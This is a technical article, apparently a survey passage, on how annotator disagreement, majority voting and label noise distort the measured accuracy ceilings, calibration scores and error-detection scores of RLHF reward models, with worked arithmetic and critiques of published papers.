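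The ceiling also depends on how many votes go into the gold label. The table gives the expected match rates for the two examples, both with 73% agreement. "Best model" means one that always picks the answer annotators are more likely to choose.

| Comparison | Flip rate of 0.161 on every pair | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| One annotator with a majority of five others | 0.817 | 0.730 |
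| Best model with one annotator | 0.839 | 0.730 |
| Best model with a majority of three | 0.931 | 0.730 |
| Best model with a majority of five | 0.968 | 0.730 |

Majority voting cancels out independent annotator errors, so if the error rate is the same for every comparison, the maximum measurable accuracy rises quickly as more annotators vote. Voting doesn't help when each annotator is equally likely to choose either response, because the majority of five such votes is as unpredictable as a single vote.

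The second row is a leave-one-out comparison, which checks each annotator against the majority of the others. It is easy to leave the annotator's own vote in the majority by mistake, which inflates the result. With three annotators and 73% agreement, the average annotator in both examples matches the majority 86.5% of the time if their own vote is included, but 73% of the time if it is excluded and ties count as half a match.

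A model scored against a majority vote can look closer to its accuracy ceiling than it is if that ceiling is taken from how often two annotators agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected experts' preferences between long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the researchers treat this as a practical upper bound on their model's accuracy, which was 65.7%. But they score the model against the majority of at least three experts. With three votes, the ceiling could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so the model may be between 6 and 26 points below it.

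*UrbanAlign* (2026) has a similar problem with half-panels. It collected votes on which of two street images looked safer, split each pair's voters into two random groups, and found that the groups' majorities agreed 81.6% of the time. Its model scored 81.8%, and the paper suggests that the category is fully solved. But agreement between two noisy halves is a ceiling on accuracy only in the coin-flip case. If each half-panel's majority is instead right independently at a constant rate, that rate is about 90%, and a perfect model would match that majority about 90% of the time.

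### Why agreeing with the majority is not superhuman

In the constant-noise example, the reward model that is right 80% of the time is less accurate than the average annotator, who is right 84% of the time. But the model matches a majority of five annotators on 78% of pairs, while two annotators match each other on only 73%. A paper that compared these two figures could wrongly conclude that the model outperforms people. The fair human figure to compare with the model's 78% is the leave-one-out rate of 81.7%.

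In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, and a language model agreed with their majority 72.0% of the time. The researchers also removed one person at a time and compared that person with the model on the same pairs. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the removed person did, which is better evidence than the first two figures that the model predicts the group well.

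*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows that a single AI judge's measured agreement with people depends heavily on whether it is compared with individuals or with their majority vote. On 168 images labelled by four people, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, within the range of the people's agreement with one another. Against their majority vote it was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that single language models agreed more with the majority vote of humans than with individual humans, and that the majority vote of language models agreed more with individual humans than a single model did. Agreement rises in both cases because majority voting removes noise from the labels it combines.

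A model can also beat a fair leave-one-out comparison, because it learns from many people's votes. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who drew each item's label at random from the same probabilities. A simple model trained on their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. The model scored higher because it always gave the likelier label, which the annotators gave only usually. Since the simulated annotators were identical, one person labelling the items twice would have produced the same result, so a model can also exceed a person's agreement with themselves.

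Whether this kind of consistency is an improvement depends on why people disagreed. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found several language models that agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, with kappas of up to 0.813 compared with 0.801 between people. It suggests that the models may filter out human mistakes, or follow the majority and miss reasonable minority views. The kappas alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

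*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) sets a stricter test. If annotators' correct answers tend to coincide, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate, which is 85.4% when they agree 73% of the time. A model counts as superhuman only if it agrees with the combined labels more often than that. In the constant-noise example with five votes per pair, it would have to be right about 88% of the time to pass. The test also assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the mistake. A reward model trained on lay readers' votes about how wings work would probably break that assumption, and it could pass the test by learning their misconception.

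### Why few votes make the ceiling too high

Researchers don't know q, so they estimate it from a handful of votes. The obvious method, averaging the winning side's share of the votes across pairs, overestimates the ceiling because chance makes one side look more popular. If annotators choose at random, the true ceiling is 0.5. But three votes must split 3–0 or 2–1, so the winning side's average share is 0.75. With five votes it is 0.6875, and even with 20 it is 0.588.

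Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias always makes the estimated error rate too low, and they bound its size. On pairs where most annotators agree, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of votes. On evenly split pairs it shrinks only with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many votes. For a set of easy photographs with about 50 labels each, they calculate that the estimate is at most 0.3 percentage points too low. Preference data has far fewer votes per pair and many more evenly split pairs, so the bias can be larger.

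The votes also have to come from the same process as the gold labels. In the photograph data, the extra labels came from people who saw shrunken images, while the original labellers had chosen from larger ones. Without correction, the estimated lowest possible error rate was higher than the rate an existing model had achieved. Probabilities from an AI judge are not a safe substitute for votes, because a perfectly calibrated judge that gave 0.5 on every pair would imply an accuracy ceiling of 0.5.

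*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports two accuracy ceilings for a dataset in which panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated designs. The panels split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. The main ceiling, 0.741, is the winning side's average share of the five votes. The paper calls this a leave-one-out figure, but it includes each designer's own vote. The other ceiling, 0.767, is the score of a model that gets full marks on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and half marks on 3–2 pairs. If the designers voted by tossing coins, either formula would give 0.6875 on average.

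The same vote counts imply that two designers agree on only 57.6% of pairs, which puts the accuracy ceiling against one new vote between 0.576 and 0.695. The splits among the five votes per pair help narrow this range. If noise is constant across pairs, that agreement rate predicts 16.5% of pairs splitting 5–0, 38.6% splitting 4–1 and 44.9% splitting 3–2, close to the observed shares. A mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips predicts 20.5%, 26.5% and 53.0%. The ceiling against one designer is therefore probably near 0.69, while the ceiling against the majority of five could be about 0.83. This makes 0.741 too high for single-designer labels and too low for majority labels.

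Zhu and colleagues trained a model that matched the panel's majority 61.1% of the time, which they describe as about 13 points below the single-designer ceiling. But a true leave-one-out calculation from their vote counts, with ties counted as half, gives the average designer only 60.2%. The model therefore agrees with the majority roughly as often as a designer does, though still well below what the labels might allow. Their warning that any accuracy above 78% probably comes from leaked test data also looks too strict.

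Selecting pairs with a clear winner makes the bias worse. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that individual listeners matched the majority 76.4% of the time on recordings from commercial speech systems, counting only pairs with a clear majority. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each pair into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed 53% of the time, so many of the clear majorities must have been due to chance.

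*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) tries to correct the bias in estimated accuracy ceilings on GoEmotions, a set of short texts, each labelled for emotion by about three people. The study splits each text's annotators into two groups and uses one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier, so that the same chance majorities can't affect both. It reports accuracy against one random annotator separately from accuracy against a majority. It also uses several statistical methods to estimate how much disagreement additional annotators would have revealed, and tries to remove annotators' slips.

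The estimated share of a classifier's error that no model could avoid depended heavily on the estimation method. For a classifier with an error rate of about 39% on seven emotion categories, estimates ranged from 0.38, which leaves plenty of room to improve, to 1.03, which would mean the classifier has already passed the supposed limit. Inoshita treats a value above 1 as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked, and concludes only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. That figure is cautious because it excludes estimated annotator slips, which are still present in the votes used for scoring. With three votes per item, whether a model appears to have reached the human ceiling depends mostly on the estimator.

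### TripScore's correction for noise

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the constant-noise model to travel plans. The researchers asked 203 travel experts to compare itineraries, with three experts judging each of 1,468 pairs and choosing either plan or neither. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time, which implies that each expert is right 83.9% of the time if wrong choices are spread evenly over the other two options. The automatic scorer matched the experts' labels on 60.3% of pairs. The researchers adjust this to about 68.9% agreement with the hidden true answer, which they describe as 82.1% of the human ceiling.

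The adjustment overstates the scorer's accuracy because Qu and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority of three experts but corrected it as if a single expert had supplied each label. Under their own noise model, when three experts produce a majority, that majority is right about 96% of the time, and correcting for this gives an accuracy of only about 0.62. The 82.1% is the scorer's estimated accuracy divided by a single expert's accuracy. It is not a percentage of the maximum possible score, since a perfect scorer would get 119%.

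The researchers checked their model by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted 59.4% and observed 59.0%, but three votes per pair are again too few to test the model well. If experts always agreed on 43% of pairs and chose at random between the two plans on the rest, all three would agree 57.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 59.0% with 1,468 pairs. In that case, even a perfect scorer would match a single expert only 72% of the time, and the correction would be unjustified.

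### Agreement rates from 2019 to 2026

Early RLHF researchers knew that people often disagreed about which text was best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time (chance is 25%), but matched the hired annotators on only 38% of sentiment tasks and 46% of summaries. Later projects mostly asked annotators to compare two texts. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that newly hired annotators who had not taken a screening test agreed with each other slightly more often than those who produced its training data.

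More recent datasets often cover specialised judgements. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) concerns how AI agents handle private information, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) concerns legal answers. The table shows how often two people agreed; the figure for TASTE is calculated from its vote splits.

| Source | What people compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | 72% |
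| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers, training annotators | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers, new annotators | 77.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | Travel plans (three options) | 71.7% |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 71.4% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Agents' responses | 78.1% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Legal answers | about 80% |
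| Zhu and colleagues | Graphic designs | 57.6% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | 56.0% |

There is no sign that agreement has risen since 2020. It seems to depend more on the material and how the pairs were selected than on the year. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which makes it harder to choose between them. The legal figure comes from a check of 5% of 1,331 pairs, so it could easily be several points off.

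Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, so it can't be compared directly with an agreement rate. The overall weighted kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* does not mean that annotators picked the same answer 89% of the time. Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response left out something important, nearly as often as on preferences, but kappa was only 0.120 because so few responses had this fault. For a choice between two answers in random order, an unweighted kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 73% agreement corresponds to 0.46. The weighted kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can't be converted this way.

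People may agree with their own earlier choices no more often than they agree with someone else's. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The paper therefore tests its models only on the strong preferences. This raises the limit on measured accuracy but excludes the close calls, where a reward model's uncertainty estimates matter most.

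## Calibration scores with single, majority and soft labels

Calibration tests need to include pairs of closely matched responses, because only those pairs show whether a response given a probability of 0.6 is preferred 60% of the time. But a reward model's calibration score on these pairs depends on how researchers turn votes into gold labels. A well-calibrated model looks overconfident if one error-prone annotator labels each pair, and a model that predicts the vote share perfectly looks underconfident if the gold label is the majority vote of a panel whose tastes differ.

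### How flipped labels make a model look overconfident

Take all the pairs on which a reward model gives its favoured answer a p of 0.95, and suppose that this answer really is the better one in 95% of them. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the hidden true answer. An annotator with flip rate e now labels the pairs. If m is the true frequency, the observed frequency follows the same formula as measured accuracy:

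m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e = e + (1 − 2e)m

With a flip rate of 0.161, a true frequency of 0.95 becomes an observed frequency of 0.805, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by 14.5 points. The gap is 8 points at a true frequency of 0.75 and zero at 0.5. It widens as the predicted probability rises above 0.5, which is also the usual pattern of overconfidence.

Testing on more pairs does not close the gap, because the gap isn't sampling error. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) derive a more general version of the formula, in which annotators have different error rates. They point out that neither averaging several annotators' labels nor taking a majority vote generally removes the distortion. In the example, averaging leaves the observed frequency at 0.805. A majority vote is wrong less often than a single label, but it raises the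 frequency only to 0.888 with three votes and 0.921 with five.

Developers who act on the distorted scores can make a model's calibration worse. The usual way to recalibrate a model is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by a single number T, the temperature, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability p. A T above 1 pulls every p towards 0.5 and a T below 1 pushes every p towards 0 or 1, without changing the model's choices. Hanada and Futami simulated error-prone annotators on a dataset for predicting people's incomes and fitted T to their labels. ECE against the original labels rose from 6.6% to 12.2%. They also tested real annotators' labels for photographs, where recalibrating bin by bin to the annotators' votes cut ECE against those votes from 2.8% to 0.5% but raised it against the dataset's reference labels. They propose a version of ECE that corrects for each annotator's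 estimated error rates.

### How majority votes make a model look underconfident

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, and 70% of the population prefers one of the answers because tastes differ. A reward model that gives this answer a p of 0.70 predicts the vote share exactly. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each such pair, the label names the favoured answer 70% of the time and the calibration gap is zero. If three annotators vote, the favoured answer wins with probability

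0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

As in the wing example, a response that each annotator prefers with probability 0.70 wins the majority vote 78% of the time with three votes, 84% with five, 95% with fifteen and more than 99% with 51. Scored against these majority labels, a reward model's p of 0.70 looks too low by 8, 14, 25 and nearly 30 points, respectively.

The distortion from majority voting depends on each pair's vote share. It is zero at a vote share of 0.5 or 1, and with three votes it peaks at just under 10 points, at a vote share of about 0.79. In the earlier example, where annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, a model that predicts every vote share exactly has no calibration gap, however many people vote.

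In the constant-noise example, the vote share for the better answer is 0.839 on every pair. Consider two reward models that always favour the better answer. The vote-share model gives it a p of 0.839 and the near-certain model gives it a p of almost 1. This is their ECE on a large test set:

| Votes behind each gold label | Vote-share model | Near-certain model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
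| 3 | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| 15 | 0.160 | 0.001 |

The vote-share model has the better ECE with one vote per pair and the near-certain model has the better ECE with three, although only the number of annotators changed. Published ECE figures for reward models are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state how many votes lie behind each label. The table also doesn't show which model is better, because that depends on why annotators disagree. Near-certainty is justified if the minority votes are mistakes, but the vote-share model is right if they reflect taste.

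Majority labels have a matching effect in training. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that a model trained on majority labels becomes roughly calibrated to the chance that a majority picks an answer, not the chance that one annotator does. In the paper's simplified setting, a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the margins grow roughly with the square root of the number of annotators, so they about double when the number of annotators quadruples.

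Reward models seem to behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels from four annotators and another on every vote. On diverging MultiPref pairs, the models' average confidences were 0.798 and 0.663, which correspond to margins of 1.37 and 0.68, a ratio of about two. The theory predicts a larger margin for the model trained on majority labels, but the close match in size is probably luck, since these are averages over very different pairs. A test that also uses majority labels from four annotators would not reveal the inflated margins, because its observed frequencies are inflated in the same way.

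Training on majority labels can help when a model is based on wrong assumptions about how annotators vote. Cheng and colleagues find that such a model's choices still improve with more annotators if it is trained on majority labels, but not if it is trained on every vote.

### The argument against ECE when people disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the usual ECE is the wrong measure for any task on which people legitimately differ. Their argument runs as follows:

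1. For each item there is a distribution of labels that people would give it, and each annotator's label is an independent draw from that distribution.
2. A classifier that outputs exactly this distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
3. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if it matches the majority label.
4. A classifier that outputs the vote distribution always gives its highest probability to the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%.
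5. Wherever people disagree, that highest probability is below 100%, so the classifier's average confidence is lower than its accuracy.

The classifier's ECE is therefore above zero, although the classifier should count as perfect. It could only reach an ECE of zero by moving its probabilities away from what people think.

The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on the claim that a model is perfectly calibrated when its probabilities match the votes. That is plausible for the gold and silver necklaces, where there is nothing to know beyond what people prefer, but not for a question of fact. If 100 annotators are each right 70% of the time, independently, and 70 of them choose the same answer, that answer is almost certainly correct and a p of 0.70 really is underconfident. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that telling disagreement from noise is an important challenge, and that assuming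 a single distribution for all annotators is a simplification.

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its creators chose items on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed. For example, asked whether "The woman is sewing" follows from a sentence about an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, people split 35, 31 and 34 across the three answers. Baan's team trained RoBERTa, a language model, on a standard dataset for this task and compared it with an "oracle" that outputs the 100 people's vote shares.

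| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Entropy error, average size (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Distribution error, average (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

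The classifier that outputs the exact shares of human votes has the worst ECE of the three. Its ECE of 0.25 means that the winning label got about 75% of the votes on average, and it would be smaller on items that weren't selected for disagreement. The 0.03 is a best case for temperature scaling, because the researchers deliberately chose the temperature using the test items themselves.

The last three rows show the measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead. All three compare the classifier with the votes item by item, so they need no bins.

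- The **human entropy calibration error** is the entropy of the predicted distribution minus the entropy of the votes. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a reward model gives a p of 0.90 to an answer that 70% of people prefer, the entropies are 0.33 and 0.61, so the error is −0.29 and the model is too decisive. A p of 0.30 would get an error of zero, though, because a 30–70 split is exactly as spread out as a 70–30 split.
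- The **human ranking calibration score** is the share of items on which the classifier puts all the labels in the same order as the voters. With only two answers, it is the same as accuracy against the majority.
- The **human distribution calibration error** adds up the absolute differences between predicted probabilities and vote shares and halves the total. For a preference pair this is just |p − q|, or 0.20 in the example.

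Only the distribution error adds much for reward models, because the entropy error does not depend on which answer people prefer and the ranking score is an existing measure renamed.

Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by about four-fifths but its distribution error by only 0.04. After scaling, fewer individual predictions were very bad, but fewer matched the votes almost exactly, because a single temperature also flattened the predictions that were already right. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, which means the predictions went from more concentrated than the human votes to less concentrated.

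To estimate how good a classifier could realistically be, Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for an ideal one, each from 20 of the 100 votes on every item. The stand-ins' two sets of distribution errors were nearly identical in shape, differing by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. RoBERTa's errors differed from theirs by 0.500 before temperature scaling and 0.454 after. The comparison slightly favors the stand-ins, because their 20 votes are among the 100 used to score them, but that can't explain a gap this large.

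Later work on disagreement has taken up this criticism. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.62 for a label that 62% of annotators chose, with the rest split 25% and 13% between two other labels. ECE computed against the majority label treats that model as underconfident, so the paper scores predictions against the full distribution of votes.

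### Keeping ECE but drawing the labels from the votes

The oracle's poor score comes from the majority label, so another remedy is to keep ECE and change the label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, draw a label for each item at random from its vote distribution, calculate ECE, and average the results over 100 repeats. If 70% of people prefer an answer, 70% of the drawn labels favour it, so a p of 0.70 is correct. They defend this measure on the practical grounds that it captures the overconfidence a user would notice when comparing predictions with one person's judgement at a time. They call the randomly drawn vote the "true label", which is misleading where votes can be mistaken.

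Their toy example shows how the two versions of ECE can move in opposite directions. Points on a plane fall into three clusters. Annotators all agree on the label in the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label there is always 1. The researchers trained a small neural network and then applied temperature scaling, using majority labels for both. ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against drawn labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident everywhere, including in the middle cluster. Two other standard recalibration methods also brought ECE against drawn labels to about 9.7%. If the clusters are equally large, overconfidence alone could raise it to at most 10%, because a network certain of label 1 in the middle cluster would be off by 30 points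 on a third of the data.

Tao and colleagues explain this as a built-in bias of temperature scaling. Suppose a reward model has a margin of 2 on a group of pairs where 70% of people prefer its favoured answer. If every gold label names that answer, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and p approaches 1. Fitting T to the vote share instead gives the value at which p is 0.70:

T = 2 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 2.36

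Pairs that the model gets wrong push T back up, so in practice the fitted temperature stays above zero but is still too low. The bias grows with the size of the panel. For the same pairs, the best T is 1.55 with majority labels from panels of three, 1.22 with panels of five and 0.68 with panels of fifteen. Tao and colleagues also found that, on one dataset, temperature scaling did worse against drawn labels when more annotations went into the majority labels.

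They also show that the error grows with disagreement if the model is about equally confident on disputed and undisputed items. Reward models seem to meet that condition, since Zhang and colleagues found similar confidence on diverging and agreed pairs.

The remedy is to fit the recalibration to the votes. The table gives ECE against drawn labels for two of the datasets, CIFAR-10H (small photographs with about 51 labels each) and ChaosNLI. "Flexible map" means Dirichlet calibration, which can rescale and mix the scores of all the labels.

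| Recalibration method | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Flexible map, majority labels | 4.46% | 11.55% |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Temperature, one random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Flexible map, all votes | 1.25% | 2.57% |
| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57% | 4.16% |

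Recalibrating on majority labels still helps a model that starts out badly overconfident, as the ChaosNLI column shows. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found the same for a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying, where recalibrating on majority labels lowered the Brier score against the annotators' label distribution from 0.294 to 0.182. But a more flexible method does not correct the error that comes from fitting to majority labels. In Tao and colleagues' results, the flexible map did slightly worse than temperature scaling when both were fitted to majority labels, and better when both were fitted to the annotators' votes.

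The bottom four rows are too close to rank on ChaosNLI. Each draw has only one label per item, so even a perfect model shows chance gaps between p and the observed frequency. Averaging over 100 draws doesn't cancel these gaps because they are absolute values. With about 1,550 test items spread evenly over ten bins, a perfect model would score roughly 3%.

The smoothed labels in the last row don't require individual votes. The method computes the average probability that the model assigns to labels other than the majority label, then spreads that amount evenly over all the labels. This works if that average happens to be close to the annotators' average disagreement. On a set of skin images it was not, and the method gave a temperature of 3.98, while fitting to the votes gave 2.68.

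Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, separately tests the bias. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to votes was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to hard labels. The resulting loss in Brier score averaged 0.079 on language tasks and only 0.003 on photographs, about which people rarely disagree. But Dogah fitted the two temperatures to different items as well as different kinds of label, which probably exaggerates the language result. In five of the six language cases, the temperature fitted to votes also had the lower ECE against majority labels, which the change of label type alone would not explain. Tao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they used the same items throughout.

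None of these experiments involved preference pairs, and for two of their four datasets Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators from a table of how often dermatologists confuse different conditions. Researchers could repeat the work on reward models, since *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has assembled vote shares for four preference datasets with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each. Recalibration would also be simpler there, because the order of two answers is arbitrary. It should therefore treat them symmetrically, which reduces the flexible map to a single temperature.

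Recalibrating to the votes makes ECE against majority labels worse, because the same p cannot be both the share of people who prefer an answer and the chance that a large majority does. For developers who need calibration to both votes and majority labels, Tao and colleagues suggest recalibrating to the votes first and then applying ordinary temperature scaling. If both steps use temperature scaling, the second undoes the first.

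### Why one random vote per pair is enough

Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn vote per item works about as well as the full distribution, which is their most useful result for anyone with a limited budget. On CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 3.17 with one vote and 3.18 with all of them. ECE differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

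Log loss makes this possible because it is linear in the label. If Y is 1 when a random annotator prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, the expected loss for a forecast of p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is exactly the loss against the vote share. A single vote is a poor guide to the vote share on its own pair, but its errors average out over thousands of pairs, and the researchers are estimating only one number, T.

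The Brier score has the same property. Write the difference between forecast and vote as (p − q) − (Y − q). Squaring it gives

(p − Y)² = (p − q)² − 2(p − q)(Y − q) + (Y − q)²

The average of Y is q, so the middle term averages to zero. The average of the last term is the variance of a single vote, q(1 − q). Therefore

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If q is 0.70, a reward model with a p of 0.90 has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Only 0.04 of that comes from the model's error, while the other 0.21 comes from annotator disagreement and is added to every model's score on that pair.

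It follows that single votes preserve the difference between two models' expected Brier scores, provided that researchers test both on the same pairs. The model closer to the vote shares has the better expected score, by the same amount as if the vote shares were known. Other comparisons do not survive:

- **Percentage improvements.** Going from a p of 0.90 to a p of 0.70 removes all of the model's error on this pair, but the score falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, or 16%.
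- **Comparisons between datasets.** A model can score worse on one dataset than another just because people disagree more about its pairs.
- **Comparisons on different subsets.** If two models each set aside their own most uncertain pairs, the remaining pairs may differ in how much people disagree.
- **Comparisons of how well models predict the hidden true answer.** With a flip rate of 0.161, a p of 0.805 gets a better expected score than the correct p of 0.95.

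Majority labels can make an overconfident reward model score better than an accurate one, because they replace q with the chance of winning a majority. Suppose that q is 0.70 and two reward models give a p of 0.70 and 0.85. Against one random vote, their expected Brier scores are 0.210 and 0.233, so the accurate model scores better (lower is better). Against a majority of five, the scores are 0.155 and 0.137, which puts the overconfident model ahead.

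The Brier score also catches errors that ECE misses, even when the labels are random votes. *Calibrated Preference Learning* uses a weather forecast to illustrate this. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain in two different situations, and it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the errors cancel out. Similarly, a reward model might give p = 0.70 for a group of pairs, half with a vote share of 0.50 and half with 0.90. The observed frequency is 0.70 and ECE is zero, but p is wrong by 0.20 on every pair. The Brier score is 0.04 higher than a perfect forecast's. The distribution error would also show this, but it needs many votes per pair. With one vote, the forecast that minimises the expected value of |p − Y| is 1 whenever q is above 0.5, so the measure would reward overconfidence.

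The single vote has to be random. A vote drawn from HelpSteer2's filtered annotations would understate disagreement, and if one person labelled the whole dataset, recalibration would fit that person's tastes. But many preference datasets already have one label per pair from a varied pool of annotators. For calibration to the vote share, those labels are a better target than majority labels, which cost several times as much to collect.

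### Why noisier training data lowered ECE

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reported that noise in the training labels improved the calibration of reward models. This doesn't contradict the formula for flipped labels, by which noise makes a calibrated model look worse, because the formula concerns noise in the test labels. They took four preference datasets, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, trained reward models on the result, and measured ECE on RewardBench, whose labels they left alone. For a reward model built on Llama 2 and trained on UltraFeedback, ECE was 0.183 without added noise and 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped.

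Flipped labels in the training data pull the model's probabilities towards 0.5. If a model would learn a probability of p from clean labels, its best fit with a share r of them flipped is r + (1 − 2r)p. With 30% of labels flipped, 0.95 becomes 0.68, and no probability should exceed 0.70. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage across models and datasets. The models' choices changed much less. The UltraFeedback model kept 93.6% of its accuracy on held-out pairs at 30% flips, and performance on RewardBench stayed fairly stable up to that noise level.

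The shrinkage helps a model that starts out overconfident. Suppose a reward model is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 0.88, so it is overconfident by 18 points. Training with 30% of labels flipped would lower its average confidence to about 0.65. If its choices stayed the same, it would be underconfident by 5 points, and its ECE could fall accordingly. The noise acts as a crude form of temperature scaling and doesn't help the model identify doubtful predictions. Fitting a temperature would have much the same effect without corrupting the training labels.

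More noise in the training labels would eventually produce a useless model with an excellent ECE. Shen and colleagues score every pair in both orders, so exactly half of their test labels are 1. A model that predicts p = 0.5 for every pair therefore has an ECE of zero, as they point out. Training with half the labels flipped leads to the same predictions, because the labels then contain no information about which answer is better.

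A newer experiment confirms that accuracy can stay fairly high when many training labels are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced different shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on clean data. Accuracy on RewardBench was still 75.7% with half the labels random, and fell to 53.2% when all of them were random. A developer who checks only accuracy and ECE could therefore miss serious noise in the training data, because accuracy falls slowly and ECE may even improve.

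Accurate reward models tend to have low ECE. *Calibrated Preference Learning* compared models on RewardBench 2 and found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and low ECE, which was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a model with 69.6% accuracy had an ECE of 26.7%, and one with 90.9% accuracy had an ECE of 5.2%. This is partly because the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout can't exceed its error rate, since confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that is right 91% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of only 9%, even though its probabilities don't indicate which predictions are wrong.

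## Error-detection scores when some labels are wrong

Error-detection scores such as AUROC measure what ECE misses, but they depend on the gold labels to identify which predictions are errors. Because a preference label has only two values, flipping it always makes a correct prediction count as an error, or an error count as correct.

### How many observed errors are label mistakes

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of 1,000 pairs, and one annotator labels each pair with the flip rate of 0.161 from the earlier example. The labels sort its predictions like this:

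| | Label correct | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right (800 pairs) | 671 count as correct | 129 count as errors |
| Reward model wrong (200 pairs) | 168 count as errors | 32 count as correct |

Of the 297 observed errors, 129 (43%) are label mistakes. Of the 703 predictions that count as correct, only 32 (4.6%) are wrong. Labels are flipped at the same rate whether the prediction is right or wrong, but four times as many predictions are right. A developer who reads the observed errors to find where the reward model fails would spend nearly half the time on pairs it got right.

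As reward models improve, label mistakes make up a larger share of their observed errors. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the share would be 78%.

### AUROC when the mistakes are random

Let c be the share of observed errors that are truly correct predictions (0.434 here), and d the share of observed correct predictions that are truly wrong (0.046). Let A be the AUROC that perfect labels would give. AUROC compares a random observed error with a random observed correct prediction. Either one may be mislabeled, so there are four kinds of comparison.

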